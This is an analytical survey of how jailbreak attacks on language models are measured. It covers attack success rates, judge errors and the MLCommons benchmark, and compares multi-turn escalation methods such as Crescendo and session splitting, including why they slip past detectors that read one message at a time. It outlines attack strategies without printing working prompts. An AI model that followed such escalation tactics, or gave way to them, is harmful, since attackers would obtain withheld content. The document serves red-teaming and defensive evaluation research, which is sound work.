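# Attacks that single-message jailbreak studies leave out: multi-turn escalation, system-prompt attacks, tool exploits, fine-tuning and white-box access

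## What a single-message jailbreak study measures

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model produce content that its safeguards are supposed to withhold, from hate speech to instructions for building weapons. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers mostly test for jailbreaks by sending a model single messages and counting how often it replies with something it should have refused. These tests leave out attackers who build up to a harmful request over a long conversation, tamper with the instructions an application's developer has given the model, plant text in a web page the model will read, retrain the model, or study its internal workings.

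### Models, safeguards and messages

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. They first train it on an enormous quantity of internet text, from which it absorbs harmful knowledge along with everything else. They then train it on good answers that people have written and on people's choices between competing answers, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. A model with this further training is called safety-trained, but learning to refuse does not erase the harmful knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attackers who try to "recover or re-enable" the harmful capabilities, and defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model may output.

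OpenAI (2024) describes a chat model's input as a list of messages, each with a role: platform, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. The system prompt contains instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation, such as telling the model to act as a concise financial assistant. Companies train their models to rank these instructions above the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses the term "Chain of Command" for the scheme that decides which instructions apply. Tools are software that the model can operate, such as a search engine or an email account, and their output is added to the model's input as text.

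All of this fits into one function. Let a model's reply be

M(θ, s, h, u, d)

where θ (theta) stands for the weights, s for the system prompt, h for the conversation so far, u for the user's message and d for content from tools or documents. The notation is not standard, though Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write something close to it: a reply is L(P; φ), with P for the prompt and φ for the configuration, system prompt included. Splitting the configuration up makes it possible to say which piece of it an attacker has got hold of. M is also a random function. Models usually choose each next word by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the likeliest word, so the same five inputs can bring a refusal now and a full answer a minute later.

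In a single-message study, the attacker writes only the user message u. There is no earlier conversation or outside content, so h and d are empty. The experimenter fixes the system prompt s, and the model's weights θ stay fixed and hidden from the attacker. Each class of attack that these studies exclude gives the attacker access to one of the other variables.

| Class of attack | Variable it opens | What the attacker does |
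|---|---|---|
| Single-message attack (the usual test) | u | Writes one message |
| Multi-turn escalation | h | Builds up a conversation and uses the model's earlier replies |
| System-prompt attack | s | Extracts, overrides or rewrites the developer's instructions |
| Tool-use exploit | d | Plants text the model will read, or turns its software to harmful actions |
| Fine-tuning attack | θ (write) | Trains the model further to weaken its refusals |
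| White-box attack | θ (read) | Uses the weights or internal activity to find a way past them |

Some attacks fit this definition imperfectly. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an attacker may use the model's last reply to write a better prompt. The model receives only the new prompt, so h is still empty and the attack still counts as single-message. M does not include sampling settings such as temperature, but one of the 17 jailbreaks in *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes only those settings and leaves the question as it is.

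### What a threat model specifies

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, control and resources. NIST distinguishes four goals: disrupting a generative system, making its output serve the attacker's purposes, extracting private information, and misuse, which means getting help that the system's owner has tried to block. Jailbreak studies concern misuse. A white-box attacker has everything, including the weights, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between.

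NIST lists four capabilities that describe what an attacker controls, and they map fairly well onto the notation. Query access lets the attacker control u, and also h if the service keeps a conversation going. Control of resources such as web pages lets the attacker control d. Control of the model lets the attacker change θ, and control of training data lets the attacker influence θ during training. NIST lists no separate capability for the system prompt because, in its scheme, attackers reach it through their own messages.

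Studies are most often vague about the resources an attack uses. He et al. argue for counting calls to the target model. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, but only some also run a helper model. Providers limit calls and may suspend an account that sends too many hostile ones. Outsiders can count calls, but they can only estimate the computation inside a closed model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead measures the expected number of dollars an attacker spends before finding one jailbreak that works on at least a set share of the requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattacks. Finding such a jailbreak is harder than getting one answer once, and more useful to someone who wants many answers.

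Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model more formally, to help decide when two results can be compared. It consists of a criterion for what counts as a harmful reply, a population of harmful requests from which the test set is sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They insist on separating the criterion from the judge, the person or program that decides whether each reply meets it, because a judge only approximates the criterion, sometimes badly.

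### Two ways of counting

The standard result of a jailbreak study is an attack success rate, or ASR. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, and it often means something else. Suppose a study has R harmful requests and makes N attempts at each. Write xᵢₙ = 1 if the judge rules that attempt n at request i succeeded, and 0 if not. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, set out the two main formulas, which in this notation are:

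ASR averaged over attempts = (1 / (R × N)) × Σᵢ Σₙ xᵢₙ

ASR at N = (1 / R) × Σᵢ maxₙ xᵢₙ

The averaged rate is the share of all attempts that worked. The rate at N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts worked. The two are equal when N = 1 but can be very far apart when N is larger, so an "ASR" figure is hard to interpret unless the paper says which rate it means.

A single-message attack need not be a single attempt. The attacker can send the message, get a refusal, open a fresh conversation and send it again, and h is empty every time. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

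1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 5% and N = 20 that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who can try twenty times will therefore probably get an answer to a request that the model refuses nineteen times in twenty. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even at p = 1%, 90 tries give about 60%. The formula can also be used to find p from the success rate over several tries. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts, in a passage that covers prompt injection as well as other attacks. If those attempts were independent, each would have a success rate of just under 7%.

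### Where the simple formula fails

The 64% rests on two assumptions, and real data break both. One is that every request has the same chance of success on each try. Suppose a study tests 100 requests and finds an average success rate of 5% per try. If each request has a 5% chance, 64% of them will succeed at least once in 20 tries. If five requests always work and 95 never do, the average is still 5%, but only 5% of requests will ever succeed, whether the attacker tries 20 times or 2,000.

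Newer models look more like the second case. Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to six models. On GPT-4o, 7% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply within 5 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, that figure would have risen to about 69% within 80 tries, but it rose only to 11%. On Vicuna, an older open model with weak safeguards, it rose from 58% to 98%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as an unknown that varies from request to request, instead of extrapolating from one average.

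The other assumption is that each attempt is a new chance to succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as separate attempts only if something varies between them, either the wording of the prompt or the model and its defences. At temperature zero, a model will in principle give the same reply to a fixed prompt every time.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if all k attempts work. An attack with a 90% chance per try would almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but it would work all ten times only 35% of the time. Counting a single success as enough makes sense for an attacker who needs just one set of instructions, while the stricter rule is better for testing whether a jailbreak is dependable.

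Studies have mixed these measures in ways that change their conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison on a Llama 2 model in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the other drew a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%. Similarly, in *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues score one reply per jailbreak prompt for every method but one, which they count as successful if it works under any of 50 settings.

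Even when two attacks get the same budget, their ranking can depend on its size. He et al. compared TAP, in which a helper model keeps rewriting the prompt and discards unpromising versions, with Best-of-N, which makes random small changes and tries again. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% with 5 calls per request, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% with 100. A developer who blocks an account after ten suspicious messages should care about the results at small budgets, while the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and question without limit, should care about those at large budgets.

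### The judge moves the number too

In nearly identical experiments, three of these teams repeatedly sent a Llama 2 chat model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and checked whether it ever complied. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies per request and found that the model complied at least once with 83% of requests, not far below the 88% that the best jailbreak had achieved on that model in an earlier evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies per request and got 50%, or 100% under a cruder judge. Luo and Han got 9% with 80 tries.

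These figures do not all estimate the same thing. The temperatures (2.0, 0.8 and 1) and the requests differed. The 83% came from a set of 160 requests, some of which, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves point out, are hardly forbidden, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The judges also differed, which may matter most. The 100% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues comes from a program that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The 50% comes from a language model that scores how specific and convincing the reply is, and some of the replies in that experiment were incoherent or off topic.

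The same study has a starker case, an attack that translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The phrase-matching program gave it 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, and the scoring model gave it 2.7%, the lowest. When the team read Vicuna's replies, 31 of 50 were translations of the request back into English. These replies neither refused the request nor helped with it, so the 96.0% does not seem to measure anything an attacker would want.

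### A model case: the MLCommons benchmark

The most thorough recent single-message study is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems. It defines the attacker as someone who submits one text prompt and sees the reply, with no access to weights, system prompt or internal states. It excludes long conversations, images, tool-using systems, extraction of the system prompt, and attacks on training or weights, on the ground that these need different access assumptions and test protocols.

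The eight systems are open-weight models, chosen by a rule based on download counts. Three have fewer than 31 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights): Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Anyone can download and alter these models, but the test treats them as black boxes.

The study uses 264 harmful requests, which the team calls seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, hate and privacy. The team tried about 12,000 public prompts on twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. It then ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely, and two reviewers picked the final set from the top 75 for each hazard. The team wanted hazardous requests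 that most systems still handle well, so that there would be safe behaviour for a jailbreak to break. Because of this selection, the plain-request results do not estimate how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

Each system received every seed prompt both in its original form and in versions transformed with published jailbreak techniques, always in a fresh conversation. The team implemented twelve techniques, dropped one because the automated judge could not handle it, and keeps them secret so that developers cannot train against them. The judge scored every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it gives practical help in carrying it out. For most hazards, a reply that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

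The headline measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

A system that replies safely to 90% of plain requests and 70% of transformed ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Subtracting the plain result matters because some replies would have been unsafe even without the attack.

Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreak attempts. In terms of the two formulas above, 18.65% is an average over attempts, so it describes an attacker who picks a technique at random and tries once. Techniques based on role-play and templates averaged 35.7%, and those that wrap the request in a structured format averaged 32.8%. Attacks that encode or perturb the text averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests. An attacker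 who knows which techniques work would therefore succeed about twice as often as the 18.65% average, even with a single attempt.

The gap was concentrated in the smaller models. The three of them had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero to give the overall mean of 7.57. Maple and colleagues call the size difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. They also warn against reading the fall from 19.8 points in their earlier version 0.5 as progress, since the systems, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed.

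Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies most for the hazards where models refuse direct requests most reliably. The share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The starting percentages come from small samples of 192 replies per hazard (24 prompts put to eight systems), so 1.56% is three unsafe replies.

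### Safer under attack

Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, so their gaps were negative. In version 0.5, MLCommons had tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is correct. The systems may be robust. They may fail to decode or follow the transformed prompt, and so reply harmlessly out of confusion. They may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. Developers can train for this, and such a system might also refuse a harmless question in the same format. Or the measurement may be at fault, because of the settings that govern how a model words its replies or because the judge cannot interpret a disguised reply.

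Confusion seems the least likely explanation here, because all three models are in the larger class and more capable models are generally better at following strange instructions. It is more plausible that the models refuse because of how the prompt looks, which could be tested by putting innocent requests through the same transformations. Maple and colleagues say they may in future separate refusals triggered by the wrapping from those triggered by the request.

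The judge deserves more suspicion than it might seem to. Checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do. If α is the true rate of unsafe replies, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Here that is 0.836α + 0.379(1 − α). If the error rates were the same for plain and transformed prompts, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by 0.836 − 0.379, or about 0.46, so it would be smaller but have the same sign. Judge errors can therefore explain a negative gap only if the error rates differ between the two sets of replies.

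The judge's errors do seem to vary. With the error rates above, the formula gives at least 37.9% even for a system that never misbehaves, but the benchmark's overall figures are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the error rates from the labelled sample cannot hold across the whole benchmark. The most likely reason is that the sample, which came entirely from jailbreak prompts, has fewer of the flat refusals that any judge gets right. Maple and colleagues accept that the error may differ between systems, attacks and conditions. They advise against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on the judge mainly to grade systems relative to one another.

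## Multi-turn escalation: spreading a request over a conversation

Multi-turn escalation is an attack in which someone works towards a prohibited request over at least two messages and chooses the later ones in light of the model's replies. It opens the variable h, the conversation so far, which a single-message study keeps empty. If uₜ is the attacker's message at turn t and rₜ is the model's reply, then

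rₜ = M(θ, s, hₜ₋₁, uₜ, d)

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ followed by uₜ and rₜ

The attack succeeds if any reply meets the judge's standard of harm before the attacker runs out of turns. In an ordinary chat window, the attacker can influence the model's half of h only by choosing what to ask.

The model processes its earlier replies again at every turn, so an answer it gave at turn two can make a worse answer at turn five look like a natural continuation. The attacker also reads the replies, and can back off after a refusal or ask for more after a partial answer. Tests that replay a script written in advance keep the first effect, but the attacker can no longer adapt. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark of 10,389 such scripts, each two to six messages long. These tests are easy to repeat on new models, but they represent a weaker attacker than the definition allows.

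No single message in a multi-turn attack needs to look harmful, because a message's meaning can depend on earlier messages. The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, introduced in a paper whose title begins "Great, now write an article about that". The request is unobjectionable on its own, but whether a model should comply depends on what "that" refers to, which the model itself may have supplied one turn earlier.

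### Crescendo and the human testers

Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan published the Crescendo attack in 2024. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) ran an automated version, with one language model attacking another, and examined the successful conversations. The attacker typically opened with an informational, historical, fictional or policy question and narrowed the topic until the model supplied the unsafe content. It rarely stated the harmful request outright. These conversations averaged about three user messages and had at most seven.

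*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes Crescendo's original success rates as 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, for requests from the public set AdvBench. Sheta and Masoudi report 74.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 149 successes on 200 objectives. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's prompt outgrew a length limit, and every run that finished succeeded. The true rate is therefore between 74.5% and 100%, but probably not at the top of that range, because conversations that are going badly tend to run longer and so are more likely to crash.

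The other early landmark study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), used human attackers. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and model testing. The testers used a chat window to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences, trying 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Up to three testers tried each request, each starting from scratch and working for at most 30 minutes. Up to two reviewers checked the results, and a language model then filtered the ones they had approved.

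| Defence | Human testers, any number of turns | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

A request counts in the right-hand column if any of the six attacks succeeded on it. The testers also reached a 70.4% success rate on a fourth system, the closed model CYGNET, whose developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried.

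Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the table as a one-to-one comparison. All six automated attacks send a single message, but the columns also differ in who is attacking, how long they may take and what they can see. Two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the testers could not. More than 91% of the testers' successes took more than one message, but nobody asked the testers to try with only one, so the study doesn't show how much of their success came from the extra turns and how much from human ingenuity.

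Many of these conversations are not escalations in the Crescendo sense either, so a multi-turn study may provide little evidence about gradual escalation. Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, each labelled by its tester with one main tactic. Sheta and Masoudi count 109 labelled as a series of messages that look harmless individually but add up to a harmful request, the tactic Li, Han and colleagues consider closest to Crescendo. Another 156 mainly relied on disguising the request, and 146 on asking for it directly.

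### Four types and three places to look

Multi-turn methods have since multiplied. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45. They classify each method by what the attacker organises to reach the harmful goal.

| Type | What the attacker organises | Methods | What a defender usually has to read |
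|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of successive messages | 40 | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan behind the messages, which may change after a refusal | 32 | The whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations, with lessons passed between them | 8 | All the branches together |
| Session splitting | Pieces of the goal, each in its own conversation | 3 | All the sessions together |

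The counts come from tallying the labels in the survey's list of methods. They add up to more than 45 because most methods belong to several types. Crescendo, for example, is both a dialogue escalation and a strategy refinement, since it controls the wording of each message and also revises its approach.

In dialogue escalation, an attacker may make requests gradually more explicit, win agreement on something mild first, establish a framing that carries over into later messages, or break a prohibited question into smaller ones that look innocent. In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal and works on how to reach it. The attacker can follow a schedule written in advance, run a search guided by a score, or use another language model to reason about each refusal and try something else.

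In branching, the attacker tries several continuations of a conversation and drops the ones that go badly. The pattern across these conversations may look unusual even when each one looks ordinary. In session splitting, the attacker sends harmless-looking fragments of a request in separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere, so no conversation contains the complete request.

The survey says a defender can look for harmful intent in a single message, in a session (one complete conversation), or across several linked sessions. Of the 45 methods it lists, the intent is visible in a single message for six, only in the full session for 28, and only across linked sessions for 11. A filter that checks one message at a time would therefore lack the relevant evidence for 39 of them. Linking sessions may be practical when they come from one account, but an attacker could use several accounts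 or send different parts of a request to different companies' models.

These scopes follow from how the attacks work. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues did not run detectors to test whether reading more of a conversation improves detection.

### Does reading the whole conversation help?

Sheta and Masoudi did run one, and for their detector it mostly did not. They adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point the same way, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches the direction they share.

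The team scored user messages one at a time, in groups of neighbouring messages, and all joined together. They compared attacks with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack conversations and model | One message at a time | Groups of three | All user messages joined |
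|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's human jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.738 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| Scale AI's human jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. Sheta and Masoudi favour the explanation that harmless messages add their own gradients, which drown out the signal from the few that matter. On Qwen the order reverses, but this is weak evidence that context helps. All the Qwen scores are close to chance, and the margins of error for the best and worst of these three overlap.

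The results in the Crescendo row are more troubling for defenders. Checking single messages detected attacks no better than chance, and with more context the detector rated successful attacks as safer than ordinary chat. Real users often write about emotional, legal and violent subjects, while Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal.

None of this refutes the survey's claim that the evidence is in the session. GradSafe was given only the user's messages, because Sheta and Masoudi wanted to stop an attack before the model replied. In a Crescendo conversation, much of the evidence is in the model's replies. A detector that also read the replies would have more evidence, but the model might already have written some harmful text by the time the detector acted.

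The experiment also shows that a convenient test set can be misleading. The researchers chose a threshold for the three-message version using tidy, machine-written harmless conversations, and it flagged 8.7% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the real logs.

### More context or better order?

A conversation might succeed where one message fails because long context weakens a model's safeguards whatever it contains, or because of the order and content of the messages. Longer attacks are usually also more carefully planned, so published success rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues ran two experiments to separate them.

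In one experiment, researchers put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: asking directly, asking again with slight rewording after each refusal, up to ten times, and using Foot-in-the-Door, a published attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
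| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added two to six percentage points. If every request to GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of success on each try, ten tries would have raised the rate to about 72%, almost exactly what escalation achieved, but persistence reached only 18%. Some requests may be almost certain to fail however often they are repeated, as the repeated-sampling experiments in the previous section suggested. A conversation full of refusals may also encourage further refusals.

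That last possibility limits what the experiment can show. The experiment compares a conversation containing cooperative replies with one containing refusals, so it rules out the idea that any long conversation is enough, but any long friendly conversation might still be.

The other experiment gets closer to that question. The team took questions already graded by how malicious they were, asked several of them, and then put a harmful request to the model. One version arranged the questions in rising order of malice, another kept asking mild ones, and a third shuffled the levels. All three had the same number of turns. The success rates on seven models were:

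| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

In the results of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, the rising order tied with the mild questions on both Vicunas and with the shuffled order on Mistral, although they write that it was the strongest on all the models. There were only 50 final requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. The rising order beat its closest rival by two requests on Qwen2, three on Gemma and four on ChatGLM. Llama 3 is the only model where it led both rivals by a wide margin, at least 17 requests.

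Neither explanation fully fits the Vicuna results. A run of mild questions worked as well as escalation, which suggests that the rising pattern was unnecessary. But shuffled questions mostly failed over the same number of turns, so length alone was not enough either. Perhaps an attack on these models mainly has to avoid a sharply harmful question early on, before the model has built up a pattern of answering. That would explain why mild and rising sequences worked equally well, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

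Another result from the same team is a reason for caution about the smaller gaps. They compared several ways of pacing the escalation, including one with equal steps, which should be much like the rising order above. Equal steps reached 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama 3, where the rising order had reached 74% and 82%. The two set-ups may differ in detail, but these gaps in the results are bigger than most of the leads in the table. The best pacing also varied by model. The schedule that did best on Llama 3, with 96%, reached only 28% on Qwen2, where equal steps reached 100%.

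The evidence that adapting to replies helps is more consistent. The team tested three versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models cooperate, each with the same seven turns and number of retries. One followed a fixed plan, one chose among several plans based on their scores, and one had a language model study the whole history before deciding what to do. On GPT-4o, they succeeded on 54%, 64% and 82% of requests. The fully adaptive version beat the fixed plan by 20 to 28 percentage points on all four models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, where the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%. Part of the gain may come from having several plans, since the fixed version had only one.

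So the content of the earlier turns clearly matters, and the attacker's freedom to react probably does too. The case that steady escalation matters is weaker than the survey's text suggests.

### Budgets and judges reorder the attacks

The choice of attack method also matters, and published rankings of methods are unreliable. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework and ran them on 159 HarmBench requests. The attacks were Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (which plans a series of messages that get closer in meaning to the goal) and ActorBreaker (which can approach the goal through different characters and switch between them).

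The researchers first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model per request. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per message and no fresh starts. ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 points, depending on the target, X-Teaming lost 16 to 31, and Chain of Attack lost 12 to 35. Crescendo changed by at most about five points in either direction. Much of the other attacks' apparent strength had come from their longer searches.

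The choice of judge made at least as much difference. Each attack came with its own judge, so the team also calculated success rates that counted an attempt only when three judges agreed. With the original budget on GPT-4o, this cut Foot-in-the-Door's success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%, but Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The stricter figures probably undercount, because one mistaken judge is enough to reject a real success. Even so, the four-fifths drop for Foot-in-the-Door shows that its original judge was lenient.

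The next table shows both changes together. "As published" means the original budget and the attack's own judge, and "controlled" means ten exchanges and three judges in agreement.

| Attack | GPT-4o, as published | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, as published | GPT-5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
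| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the five, rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. It also came first on two Llama 3 models under the controlled conditions. Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on all four targets, and they are the only two that write each message after reading the reply to the previous one. The other three plan their messages in advance, though they can revise them after a failure.

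Foot-in-the-Door's lower success rate under stricter testing matters for the persistence experiment, because Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used that attack to represent escalation. They used the same GPT-4o judge for all three conditions, so escalation might well keep its lead over persistence under stricter judging. But the absolute figure of 71% on GPT-4o is much harder to trust, because a stricter test of the same attack on the same model gave 17.6%, though with different requests.

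Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming writes a distinct plan for each run. Crescendo follows the same general strategy every time, but random variation in the attacking model's wording leads to a different conversation in each run. The team ran both repeatedly under the same retry rules. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming climbed more gradually, but their final success rates were similar. Repeated attempts therefore matter for whole conversations as they do for single messages, and a tester who runs a fixed multi-turn strategy only once will understate the risk from someone who runs it many times.

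### Fifteen closed models tested both ways

Studies would lose little by leaving out conversations if single-message results predicted multi-turn results. The largest recent attempt to compare the two is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the networking company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the models' own safeguards fall short. This is a reason to check how the company produced the numbers, but not to dismiss them.

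| Model | Single message | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
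| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The last column is not a reliable measure of the effect of adding turns, because the two rates do not have comparable denominators. The single-message rate is a share of prompts, with 2,006 for each model. The multi-turn rate is a share of "attacks", of which there were 6,986 across all 15 models, or about 466 per model. These attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. A reference to success flags on "attacker-response records" suggests that an attack here is a single exchange. If so, a conversation with one harmful reply out of five would score 20%, even though the attacker got what they wanted.

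Conley and Chang also do not say that the two tests used the same harmful requests. They describe the single prompts by technique and content type and the conversations by strategy and category. The difference between the two columns may therefore reflect different requests, techniques or counting, as well as the extra turns.

The Nova results show the problem. An attacker who may send several messages can also send one and stop, so with the same requests and techniques, and with success counted per request, allowing more turns could not make the attacker do much worse. Nova Lite's 35-point fall must therefore come mainly from something other than the number of turns. The same unknown differences may have inflated or shrunk the rises for Gemini and Grok, so the 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro is not an exact measure of how much conversation reduced its safety.

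Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model faced the same kind of test within each column. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off are almost tied on single messages, at 34.05% and 34.15%, but 80 points apart on multi-turn attacks. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, with everything else in the test unchanged.

A further breakdown suggests that the model matters more than the attacker's strategy. Averaged across models, the five multi-turn strategies had success rates from about 20% for Crescendo to about 30% for role-play, but under each strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Crescendo ranked last here but first in most of the controlled tests by Zhang and colleagues, which is another sign that such rankings depend on the set-up.

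The study therefore gives good evidence that single-message scores are a poor guide to how models rank in conversation, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap between single-message and multi-turn scores for any one model. To measure that gap, a study would have to test the same requests on the same model, with the same judge and number of calls, and change only whether the attacker may continue the conversation.

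### A conversation folded into one message

Some attacks are hard to classify as single-turn or multi-turn. Ha and colleagues took the 537 human conversations published by Scale AI and combined the user messages from each into a single structured prompt, leaving out the model's replies. They tried three layouts and compared them with sending the original messages one at a time.

| Model | Replayed conversation | Each layout on its own | Best of the three layouts |
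|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The evidence is more mixed than the paper's title, which suggests that one message can replace a conversation. In 12 comparisons between one layout and the replay, the single message did better in six and the conversation did better in the other six. Folding won on every model only when Ha and colleagues took the most harmful of three replies, which gave the single message three tries against the conversation's one. When only replies with the maximum harm score were counted, the individual layouts did worse than the replay in ten of the 12 comparisons.

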